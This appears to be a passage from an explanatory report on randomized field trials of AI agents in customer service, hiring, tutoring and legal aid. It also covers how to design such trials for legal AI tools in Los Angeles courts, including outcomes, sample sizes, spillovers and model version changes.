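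Five completed studies are too few to estimate how much of an improvement in ratings usually carries over to outcomes. Two of them tested the same tool at the same company. A company testing a product it sells ran the only study that found a clear effect on what happened to people. Three used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. Only the two Penda studies and the sales study followed real patients or customers.

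Apart from Korom and colleagues' comparison of medicines and outside care, none of the studies directly checked whether the cases that experts rated highly turned out better than the rest. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release the ratings and outcomes of their 2,000 reviewed visits by the middle of 2027, which should make such a check possible. At the trial's failure rate, though, those visits would include only about 40 treatment failures, enough to detect a strong relationship between ratings and outcomes but not a moderate one.

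## Randomized trials of AI agents at work

Companies, schools and legal aid groups have also randomized access to AI systems without asking experts to rate the AI's work. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found that generative AI raised productivity by 15% to 30% in field settings. But more than 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. In some newer trials, an AI agent handles a whole conversation with a customer or job applicant, and researchers record what happens afterward.

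### Customer service at Alibaba

In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its online marketplace. The agent answered customers' questions by chat and carried out the steps needed to resolve them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results. One of its five authors works for Alibaba and the others work at universities.

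The trial covered 647 customer service workers, who worked remotely and earned a fee per chat. Alibaba used employee ID numbers to assign 302 of them to supervise the agent, while the other 345 worked without it. The data include 680,676 chats from the two weeks before Alibaba introduced the agent and the 17 days after, so the researchers could compare how much each group's results changed.

The agent took only standardized questions, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Its supervisor could watch a conversation and take over at any time. A monitoring program also handed the chat to the supervisor if the problem was too hard for the agent or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors still handled all other chats themselves.

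The table shows how results changed for workers with the agent relative to workers without it. The 95% intervals in parentheses are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | All chats | Chats the agent could take | Chats for workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3.1% shorter (1.8% to 4.5%) | 15.5% shorter (10% to 21%) | 1.8% shorter (0.4% to 3.1%) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |
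| Customers who came back about the same issue, in percentage points | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |

Wang and colleagues report a 16.8% drop in the duration of the agent's chats. They measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the result directly as a percentage, which works well only for small changes. The table gives the converted figures.

Customers clearly liked the agent's chats less, although they rated only 17% of chats. It is harder to tell whether the agent solved their problems less often. Across the trial, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. The estimated rate was higher for the agent's chats, but the difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant when the researchers analyzed the data by the hour instead of by the day, so their conclusion that the agent had little effect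 on repeat contacts may be too favorable.

The agent also improved chats it had nothing to do with. Workers who supervised it switched away from their other customers less often, and those customers gave slightly higher ratings. Because these chats were so numerous, the small gain outweighed the large loss:

0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412 ≈ +0.06

An expert who read the agent's transcripts would have noticed only the loss.

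Workers took over from the agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats it started. Wang and colleagues matched each kind of chat with similar ones from the control group, which a person handled throughout. When the monitoring program called in a worker for a technical problem, the chat lasted about 21% longer than its matches, but customers rated it the same. When it called in a worker because the customer was upset, the rating was 0.93 points lower and the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to come back. The researchers conclude that workers should step in before frustration builds up.

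That may be good advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than the results in the table because nobody randomized when workers stepped in. The monitoring program picked out chats in which the customer had become upset. The matched control chats involved similar customers and issues, but many of those customers probably stayed calm. Some of the upset customers would have been unhappy with a human worker too, so part of the 0.93 points is probably a selection effect.

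The 35% of chats that the agent finished alone took about half as long as similar chats with a person, and the customers were no more likely to come back, but they gave ratings 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated. A company could call these chats a success if it cares mainly about solved problems, but might not if it cares about customer loyalty.

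Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended. This removed the control group, so the trial can't show whether customers got used to the agent or whether workers kept giving their other chats extra attention.

### AI job interviewers

PSG Global Solutions recruits call center staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a trial in which the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications between March and June 2025. It assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to human recruiters, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

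The AI spoke to applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI, then followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked its own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

| | Assigned to AI | Assigned to a recruiter | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
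|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Started the job | 6.6% | 5.6% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| Still employed after a month | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |

Jabarian and Henkel describe these as relative increases of 12%, 18% and 17%. In absolute terms, the AI interviews led to about one more offer and one more person starting work for every hundred applicants.

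The 17% increase in retention came entirely from more people starting work, not from new hires staying longer. In the AI group, 2,172 of the 2,653 people who started were still there after a month, compared with 626 of 763 in the recruiter group, which is 82% in both cases. This is still a good result for the firm, since it found more workers who were just as likely to stay. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version of the paper that the people hired in the AI group were no less productive.

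Unlike the political scientists who forecast the phone campaign in Pakistan, the recruiters were too pessimistic. In a survey of 173 of them, 36% thought that applicants interviewed by the AI would get fewer offers, and only 15% thought they would get more. For retention, 48% expected a worse result and 13% a better one. The firm ran the survey after the trial, when 133 of these recruiters had already reviewed AI interviews, so most of them had some experience to base their answers on. They may have been wary of software that does part of their job, since only 12% thought AI would generally be good for them personally.

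The AI interviews were more thorough. Half covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. But the software failed in 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. A person reading only the transcripts would have marked down these faults, but would have found it hard to tell whether the thoroughness outweighed them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, warns that an AI can hold a fluent conversation while asking irrelevant questions.

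Recruiters gave applicants slightly higher scores after AI interviews than after human ones (an average of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90), even though the applicants interviewed by AI did slightly worse on the language test. The AI may have drawn out better answers, or recruiters may have been more lenient about interviews they hadn't conducted. We can't tell which from the scores, because recruiters knew whether a person or the AI had conducted each interview. Leniency would probably have brought in people who soon left or performed badly, but the retention and productivity results show no sign of that.

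Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter. If the firm had let everyone choose and then compared the two groups, the AI would have looked worse than it was because weaker applicants tended to choose it.

The AI reached applicants sooner but did not speed up hiring. Among successful applicants who applied online, recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after interviewing applicants themselves. The AI also may not save money. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview costs about $2.48 with a recruiter at Philippine wages and between $1.30 and $3.03 with an AI, depending on the supplier.

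Google Cloud helped fund the study. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist.

### AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found gains of different sizes. In Sierra Leone, Google tested Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini chatbot meant to lead students through a problem with questions instead of giving them the answer. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks.

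Teachers ran these lessons, setting the goals and writing the opening questions. Pairs of students worked through the material with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The researchers had registered their plan with the AEA RCT Registry, which lists 1,637 students at the final test.

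Classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. By the same conversion, the confidence interval runs from a month or two to about three years. The interval is wide partly because the researchers randomized only 48 classes, and students in the same class share a teacher.

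The estimate of the effect of use is less reliable. On average the Gemini classes used it for about 15 hours, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours that Google had asked for. Google estimates that reaching 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations, and Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, presents this as 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress. The calculation credits the whole effect to students who reached 12 hours, as if a student who used Gemini for 11 hours had learned nothing from it. The same technical report estimates a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour, which gives a much smaller figure:

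12 × 0.016 ≈ 0.19

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation a student scored above average at the start. By that estimate, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. The other classes continued with their usual lessons, so some of the gain may have come from using computers and working in pairs.

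*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found smaller gains in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The trial covered 18 middle schools over two school years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available in a chat window beside the exercises. The other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which often used other mathematics software without an AI tutor.

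Students in the chosen grades gained between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations more per school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a student who took part for all of the second year gained 0.14. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers the larger figure. He founded Khan Academy, which provided data and advice on its software but did not design or run the trial. The larger figure is relevant to a student who will attend all year, but the smaller ones are more useful to a school district, which has to plan for everyone it assigns, including students who leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve.

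Khanmigo itself may have contributed very little. Non-randomized research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor suggests similar gains per hour of practice. Students also used Khanmigo sparingly. In the second year's chat records, 96% of students wrote to it at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of sessions with a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

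An expert could have rated Khanmigo's answers highly without learning any of this. But the trial can't isolate Khanmigo's effect either, because every student who had Khanmigo also had the exercises. Isolating it would require comparing Khan Academy with and without the tutor.

The contrast with Sierra Leone suggests that the effect depends on how much people use the AI. Teachers there built the lesson around it, whereas students in Tennessee could do the exercises without it. The alternatives to the AI also differed, since Tennessee's control group had small classes and other software, while Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers. But the two results may be closer than they look, because the interval for Sierra Leone includes effects as small as Tennessee's.

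*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and their students did better on supervised, in-person exams.

However, the tools did not make students more satisfied with their courses or more active in them. A university that judged the tools by course evaluations would have concluded that they made no difference.

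### Legal help

In the best-known trial of AI in legal aid, every participant got access to AI tools, and only training and support were randomized. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people who work in the field up to two months of access to paid AI tools. They also gave a randomly chosen subset "concierge" support, which included office hours, personal assistance and examples from colleagues. They first published their results in 2024 and describe the study as the first field study of lawyers using generative AI that they know of.

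At the end, 90% of participants said they had become more productive, and 75% intended to keep using the tools. Because everyone had the tools, there was no control group to show how productive participants would have been without them. Their own impressions are a weak substitute. In METR's first trial of programmers, developers who had worked more slowly with AI believed it had sped them up.

The random assignment does provide evidence about the effect of the support. Chien and Kim report that participants who received it had significantly better results on a range of measures. Before the trial, men were much more likely than women to use and value the tools, but this gap had closed by the end. These findings give a legal aid office that has already bought an AI tool a practical reason to pay for training too. The Tennessee trial also suggests that access alone may not lead people to use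 a tool much.

None of this shows whether clients were better off. One participant, Bréyon Austin, works for a San Francisco civil rights group whose staff learned to use AI for a free drop-in clinic, according to LSC's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid*. To measure the effect on clients, the researchers would have needed to randomize which clinics or clients got AI-assisted help and then follow the cases. Two months would rarely have been long enough to see how they ended. Many participants also used AI only for lower-risk work, such as summaries, translations and first drafts, which may have little influence on the outcome of a case.

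OpenJustice, a trial from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, concerns AI advice to pro bono lawyers, who take cases without charging. It does not appear to have any published results. If the lawyers remain responsible for their cases, the trial will test whether the advice improves their work, but not what would happen if clients got the advice directly.

As of early December 2026, no completed randomized trial of a legal AI tool appears to have measured case outcomes. The Arizona trial of self-help materials followed tenants' cases, but its website used no AI. The only completed test of Stanford's AI assistant for reviewing default judgments took place in a simulated court. The claim that AI legal help improves outcomes for clients therefore rests on expert ratings, users' opinions and evidence from other fields.

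### Agents that act alone and agents that assist

Evidence from other fields is easier to apply to legal help if the AI and people divided the work in a similar way. Few of the systems in these trials worked entirely alone. The AI job interviewer conducted whole interviews without help, but a recruiter made the decision. Alibaba's agent finished about a third of its chats by itself and needed a worker for the rest. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned and led the lessons. The legal aid staff decided what to use AI for and could check what it wrote.

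A trial of an agent that acts alone can show whether an organization needs a person for that task. It makes sense to compare the agent with the person who does the job now, and matching that person may be enough if the agent is cheaper. Tannenbaum, for example, decided in advance that his sales agent would pass if it was clearly no more than 10% worse than the shops' own staff at turning conversations into sales or leads.

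A trial of an AI assistant compares people who have it with people who don't, so it measures how well the person and the AI do together. A good result is a reason to give the tool to more staff, but it can't justify removing staff. Customers at Alibaba were as satisfied as usual after technical problems only because a worker took over. Without those workers, the agent would have had to handle the 44% of its chats that the monitoring program had flagged as too hard for it.

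An agent that does poorly on its own may still be a good assistant. Customers disliked the chats that Alibaba's agent finished by itself, but company workers with access to the agent gave other customers better service.

The tool that Stanford students are building for eviction cases could be used by volunteers or by tenants on their own. In the current design, a clinic volunteer operates it, so a trial at the clinic would compare volunteers who have the software with volunteers who don't. If a legal aid group later put it online for tenants to use alone, the clinic's results would be a poor guide to how those tenants would fare, because the volunteers might have been catching the software's mistakes. The group would need another trial, with a control group of tenants who get whatever help they can find now.

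## Designing a field trial of an AI agent

Stanford researchers are working with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to prepare a test of whether legal AI tools change how cases end. They started by testing something simpler, the notice that the court sends to every tenant whose landlord has sued. The notice involves no AI, but a team testing an AI agent would have to make most of the same choices in designing its trial.

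### The Los Angeles trials

In Stanford Law School's *Justice for All*, David Freeman Engstrom, who co-directs Stanford's Rhode Center, calls the old notice "text heavy and hard to understand for anyone who isn't a lawyer." His team rewrote it in plain language that tells tenants what to do next. Some versions also link to the landlord's court papers or to a free online tool for filing an answer.

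Bernal and Caspi registered a trial of five kinds of notice, each sent with or without text-message reminders. The ten combinations, with 2,000 cases each, suit a lottery based on the last digit of the case number. They planned to send the notices from April to September 2026 and to finish the study by the end of 2027.

This is a factorial design, in which each case counts toward more than one comparison. To estimate the effect of the reminders, the researchers will compare all 10,000 cases that get them with all 10,000 that don't, whichever notice the tenant received. To estimate the effect of a link, they will compare about 4,000 cases that have it with 4,000 that don't, enough to detect a difference of 3.1 percentage points in the share of tenants who file an answer. Comparing the combinations one pair at a time would leave only 2,000 cases on each side. But pooling gives an average effect,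 so if reminders help only tenants who also have the filing link, the estimate will understate how well the two work together.

The trial has five primary outcomes, which are the ones the researchers will mainly judge it by:

- whether a tenant files an answer
- whether the case ends in a default judgment
- whether it ends in a dismissal
- whether a tenant gets a lawyer
- whether the court issues a writ of possession, the order that lets officers remove the tenant

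Filed answers are the quickest outcome to count but the furthest from what tenants care about. The Arizona self-help materials show the risk of relying on answers, because tenants who received the materials ended up owing more money. A dismissal can mean that the tenant won or had already moved out. The writ is the closest measure of losing a home, though it misses people who leave before the court issues one.

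With five outcomes and four components to test, the researchers could make 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one of the 20 would appear significant by chance even if no component had an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming a single primary outcome in advance and using a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI.

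The Stanford team plans to test three more tools with the court, according to Stanford University. The first, the Default Assistant, is the AI system that checks debt collectors' requests for default judgments. The Rhode Center describes the second, the Referral Routing Tool, as an AI system that asks people about their situation and directs them to suitable legal help. The third is a website with AI features where the two sides of a case can try to settle it.

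### Choosing the comparison

A trial measures the difference between an agent and whatever the control group gets, so the same agent can look useful or useless depending on what that is. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* (Bi, 2026) describes a Philadelphia trial that compares tenants who get text messages about their hearings with tenants who get none. The Los Angeles court can't leave tenants without a notice, so its control group gets the old notice.

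For a tool that drafts tenants' answers, the most useful control group is usually tenants who get whatever help they can find. A comparison with no help at all would exaggerate the benefit, and researchers could not stop tenants from getting help. If the agent might replace a human professional, the trial has to show that it is nearly as good as the professional. If the true win rate is 72% for both, showing that the agent is no more than 5 percentage points worse takes about 1,270 people in each group.

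Field trials are poorly suited to comparing a new model with the one it replaces. In the invented example at the start, better drafts changed the outcome for 0.6% of the tenants offered the tool. Detecting a change from 40% to 40.6% would take about 105,000 people per group, more than four times as many as Los Angeles County's eviction cases could supply in a year. Expert ratings can distinguish two such models in days.

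Researchers also have to decide what else changes along with the AI. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and the Stanford researchers did so in their simulated test of the Default Assistant. All 66 law students worked through a checklist of legal requirements, and half of them also saw the AI's recommendations. Court staff don't normally use such a checklist, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* acknowledges that it may have improved accuracy by itself. The students without AI turned down more defective requests than the court had.

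If the court compares the Default Assistant with current practice, any gain could come from the AI or from the checklist. A third group given only the checklist would separate the two effects. This group is worth adding because a checklist costs almost nothing and keeps working if a software company withdraws a model.

### Choosing what to randomize

The Los Angeles trial randomizes cases rather than people. Roommates sued together share one case, and an answer from any of them counts. If one roommate had the tool and another didn't, they would probably use it together.

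Randomizing cases is harder when a worker uses the AI, because she may learn from it. A court attorney who sees the Default Assistant flag missing proof of a debtor's address may start looking for that defect in every file, including those in the control group. The trial would then understate the AI's benefit. Penda Health avoided this problem by randomizing clinicians, and Alibaba by randomizing customer service workers.

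The Los Angeles court probably can't do the same. It handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each:

30,000 × 4 / 60 = 2,000 hours

That is roughly one full-time job, so even if several people share it, there are too few to split into two groups. The court could instead turn the assistant on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others. This would keep reviewers from switching between the two methods in a single morning, but in the weeks without the assistant they would still remember what they had learned in the weeks with it. Starting with several weeks without the assistant would at least show how they worked before they had seen it.

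Randomizing by courtroom would keep each judge's cases together, but there are rarely enough courtrooms, and their judges change. Two eviction courtrooms at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County's main civil courthouse got newly assigned judges on September 14, 2026, according to the court's *Limited Unlawful Detainer (Evictions) Judicial Assignment Changes at the Stanley Mosk Courthouse* (2026). If one of those courtrooms had been using an AI tool and the other had not, nobody could have separated the tool's effect from the judges'.

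Events at the same courthouse show why before-and-after comparisons of a new tool are so unreliable. On March 16, 2026, two weeks before the new notices were due to go out, the court began a program of extra settlement conferences there, with free legal help for low-income tenants, according to the Mayor's Fund for Los Angeles' *Thousands of Angelenos Facing Eviction Now Have a Free Lifeline Before Trial*. A before-and-after study would have credited some of that program's results to the notices. In the randomized trial, tenants have the same access to the conferences whichever notice they receive.

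The choice of whom to randomize also determines whom the results apply to. The Harvard trial included only people who had called the clinic, and they may have been unusually capable. For studying a whole court system, Greiner and Pattanayak suggest starting with everyone who has a case and no lawyer, then randomly choosing whom a legal aid office will contact. The Los Angeles notice similarly reaches everyone, including tenants who would never look for help. The drawback is that many people will ignore the offer.

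An AI agent could also make some trials affordable. Greiner and Pattanayak had to give up a planned study of asylum applications partly because a lawyer needed about a day to interview each applicant, and half of the applicants interviewed would then have received no offer. One of the Stanford student teams is building an AI telephone system that asks callers more than 100 intake questions. If it works, enrolling a control group will cost much less.

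### Spillovers between groups

A *spillover* occurs when helping one group changes what happens to the other. For example, a tenant in the treated group might show the online tool to a neighbor in the control group. This makes the control group more like the treated one, so the measured effect shrinks.

Competition for something scarce has the opposite result, making the trial overstate the benefit. Suppose legal aid lawyers can take only 2,800 of the 20,000 cases in the notice trial, or 14%, however many tenants call them. Tenants who get text reminders call sooner, so the lawyers take 1,600 of the 10,000 cases with reminders and 1,200 of the 10,000 without. That is 16% compared with 12%, which looks like a gain of 4 percentage points. But the reminders don't increase the total number of tenants with lawyers, and if the court sent them to everyone, the share would still be 14%.

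These numbers are invented, but a trial that counts representation among its main outcomes does face this risk. The risk is greater for the Referral Routing Tool, because its purpose is to send people to lawyers and other helpers with limited time. Researchers who test it should check whether the helpers were already full and count everyone the helpers served.

Spillovers can also occur when an agent changes people's workload. At Alibaba, workers who supervised the AI agent gave slightly better service in chats that did not involve it. Court attorneys who save time with the Default Assistant could likewise spend it on the control cases, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

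Researchers can measure spillovers directly by randomizing twice. They offer the tool to everyone in some courthouses, half the people in others and nobody in the rest, then check whether people without the tool do better or worse where more of their neighbors have it. This design requires many courthouses. Even Los Angeles County, which has the largest trial court in the country, has only 36, and not all of them hear evictions.

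### How many people a trial needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the rate in the control group and *p*₂ is the rate among people offered help. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the Harvard trial, about 72% of the control group won. To detect a rise to 77%, a similar trial would need

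*n* = 7.84 × (0.202 + 0.177) / 0.05² ≈ 1,190

people in each group, or about 2,380 in all. The Harvard trial had 207.

The gap between the two rates matters most, because the formula squares it. Half the effect takes about four times as many people. This is also why it is so costly when people don't use what they are offered. Suppose that using the help raises a person's chance of winning by 5 points, but the offer raises the share of people who use it by only 60 points. The effect of the offer is then 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, and the trial needs

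1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8

times as many people, or about 3,300 per group.

Randomizing groups of cases also raises the number of cases needed, because cases handled by the same worker tend to turn out alike, so each one adds less information. Statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per worker and ρ measures how alike the outcomes of one worker's cases are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). Even a ρ of 0.02 nearly triples the required sample size if each worker handles 100 cases.

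| Plan for detecting a rise from 72% to 77% | People per group |
|---|---|
| Everyone offered help uses it, and nobody else does | 1,190 |
| Significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% | 2,020 |
| Offer raises use by 60 points | 3,300 |
| Randomizing workers with 100 cases each, ρ = 0.02 | 3,550 |

Choosing participants carefully can often improve a trial more than adding participants. Since January 2026, landlords in most Los Angeles eviction cases have had to give the court any cell phone numbers they have for the tenants, according to Green Filing, an electronic filing service. Tenants whose landlords have no number can't get reminders, whichever group they are in. If the court had numbers in 60% of cases, a trial that could detect a 1.9-point effect across all 20,000 cases could detect the effect of reminders only if they raised the answer rate by at least 3.2 points among tenants they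 could reach. Including only the 12,000 cases with numbers, in both groups, would lower that threshold to 2.5 points. The comparison would still be fair because landlords supply the numbers when they file, before anyone gets a reminder. Dropping tenants who didn't read their reminders would make it unfair, because nobody knows which tenants in the control group would have read them.

A trial can also include too few cases of a rare outcome to show whether the agent affects it. The most serious failure in default judgment review is a judgment that the court should never have entered, which the Stanford audit found in 4% of cases. In the simulation, 11 of the 204 case reviews in each group involved a defect that serious. The students caught eight of the 11 without AI (73%) and nine with it (82%).

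If the Default Assistant halved the rate of these judgments in the real court, from 4% to 2%, a trial would need about 1,140 cases per group to detect it. The court has that many in a month. But its records don't show which judgments were wrong, so trained readers would have to examine every file, as they did for the audit, where three readers spent an average of 14 minutes each on every case. At that pace, 2,280 cases would take about 1,600 hours. Having the second and third readers examine only the files that the first one doubted, plus a random sample of the rest, would cut this by more than half.

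### Testing who chooses the cases

A legal aid office can screen out any cases it likes before a lottery, as long as more remain than it can take, so lawyers who complain that a lottery keeps them from choosing their cases are partly mistaken. To test whether lawyers choose well among the remaining cases, Greiner and Pattanayak proposed a trial with two rounds of randomization. The first round assigns each eligible person to a "lawyer-chooses" group or a "randomizer-chooses" group. The office picks clients from the lawyer-chooses group as usual, while a second lottery picks them from the other group. The researchers then compare the success rates of the two whole groups, including everyone who was turned away.

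An invented example shows why a trial has to count everyone in each group. Each group has 1,000 people, and the office can help 200 of them. In each group, 500 people will win their cases with or without a lawyer, 300 will lose either way, and 200 will win only with a lawyer.

| How the office picks 200 clients | Clients who win | Winners in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 70% | 540 of 1,000 |
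| Lawyers pick the cases that need them | 100% | 700 of 1,000 |
| Lawyers pick the strongest cases | 100% | 500 of 1,000 |

Lawyers who pick the strongest cases win them all but help nobody, because those clients would have won anyway. They have the same record as lawyers who pick perfectly, and a much better one than lawyers whose cases are picked by lottery. The difference shows only in the results for the whole group. Both groups must have the same number of clients, or the office could get better results just by taking more cases.

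The same design could test an AI agent that chooses cases, such as the Referral Routing Tool. Researchers would add a third group in which the agent decides who gets one of the scarce places with a lawyer. Experts could rate those decisions too, but they would have to predict in which cases a lawyer would change the outcome. In the Harvard trial, the student interviewers' ratings were poor predictors even of who would win.

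Greiner and Pattanayak mention that lawyers may work harder for clients they chose, so a better result in the lawyer-chooses group could come from extra effort instead of good judgment. A cheaper version of the design avoids this problem by having the lawyers and the agent each record whom they would pick before an ordinary lottery decides who gets the offer. The researchers then check whether the offer helped the people each had picked more than it helped the rest. Both choosers face the same cases, and neither affects who gets help. This version needs a larger sample, though. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that comparing effects between subgroups takes about four times as many people as measuring one overall effect.

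### When the model changes during the trial

The company that supplies an AI model can change it while a trial is running. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In "version drift", the company changes how it delivers the model, but the model and its name stay the same. In "product drift", the company withdraws the model or replaces it with another under the same name.

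Asking for a dated version of a model may not prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents. In May 2026, the researchers found a strong effect in eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and named version, they found none in eight more. They conclude that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a software fault could also produce a result of exactly zero in every run. A trial team would have to investigate either possibility.

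The results of slow trials also go out of date quickly. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which covers 11,628 reports, randomized trials tested models that were a median of 21 months old, and only half of the trials named the version. The delay may not be inherent in randomized trials, because among studies of model families still getting new releases, the trials were no further behind than other kinds of research. But trials in legal settings can also be delayed. Engstrom's team expected to send out the new notices from autumn 2025, but the registered start was April 2026. A similar delay in a trial of an AI tool could mean starting with an outdated model.

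The simplest remedy is to keep the model version fixed. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends this, along with repeated tests to check that the model's responses haven't changed. For a legal tool, a team could run the same hundred made-up eviction cases every week and investigate any change in the results. Other parts of an agent can change too. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system that matches patients with medical trials, recorded the versions of the code, the instructions to the model, the model's settings and the document search method. It advises treating any substantial change as a new system that needs new tests.

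If the model version stays fixed throughout a trial, participants may have a worse tool by the end than they could find elsewhere. The supplier may also withdraw the model during the trial. An organization can prevent a withdrawal by running a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, if it can afford the computers and the model is good enough. A legal tool also has to change when the law does. California has already changed tenants' deadline for filing an answer once, and a tool that kept giving the old deadline for the sake of the experiment would mislead tenants. A sensible compromise is to keep the same model, update the legal information and record the date of every change.

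The alternative is to let the agent improve during the trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for "dynamic deployment" in medicine, in which developers update a model during a trial under continuous monitoring. The trial then measures the effect of offering a maintained service, averaged over its versions. That may be what a legal aid office wants to know, since it would not freeze its software in normal use. But if an early version was harmful and a later one helpful, the average could be zero.

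Researchers can estimate the effect of each version of the agent by continuing to assign a small share of people to a control group, and comparing the people assigned to each version only with those who entered the control group in the same months. Putting 10% of people in the control group instead of half multiplies the number of people the trial needs by about 2.8, from 2,380 to 6,600 in the example of a rise from 72% to 77%. Los Angeles County has enough eviction cases to enroll that many people in two months, but few legal aid offices do.

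Some adaptive trials also assign more people to whichever version is doing better. This helps more of the participants, but the mix of cases can change as the odds of getting each version change. Researchers then have to weight the cases, as in the Harvard trial, and the weighting makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

### Control groups that already use chatbots

Researchers can withhold an agent from the control group, but people in that group can still use a free chatbot. The Stanford study that KQED reported suggests that people already use AI to help write many California lawsuits. Tenants who have to respond within ten days may use it less, but many probably still use it.

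Chatbot use by tenants in the control group doesn't bias the comparison with usual help, because chatbots are now part of that help, but it does change what the result means. If tenants given a drafting tool do no better than the control group, AI may not help tenants, or a free chatbot may help them just as much.

Chatbot use in the control group also makes effects harder to detect. Suppose 80% of the tenants offered a tool use it, while 20% of the control group use a chatbot that works equally well. The difference in use is 60 points, and the trial needs 3,300 people per group to detect a 5-point effect of use. If chatbot use in the control group rises to 40% during the trial, the difference shrinks to 40 points and the trial needs about 7,400 people per group to detect the same effect.

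*Principles and Guidelines* suggests tracking what participants use through activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings. That may work in an office or a laboratory, but a court would struggle to put software on the phones of tenants facing eviction. A short survey of a random sample from both groups would be more practical. The researchers could also run an AI-text detector on the answers tenants file, although detectors miss some AI use.

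Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI systems. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that record versions. These would make it easier to compare trials of models from successive years, but standard tasks don't measure how many people in a control group have started using a chatbot in the meantime.

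### Using expert ratings before and during a trial

An organization doesn't need a field trial to reject a tool that gets most answers wrong. The Stanford students' first program for finding defects in eviction notices, which looked for fixed patterns in the text, never got much above 20% accuracy, so they rebuilt it around a language model. Hagan and Al Haider had each student team test its prototype against five "gates". They suggest that most organizations should require a tool to pass three of them before trying it on real cases. Its answers must be accurate when checked against expert-reviewed answers, its intended users must be able to use it, and a person must control any decision that could harm someone.

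At this stage, experts should look especially hard for the rare, serious errors that a trial could miss. They should also see several answers to the same question, since a model can respond differently each time.

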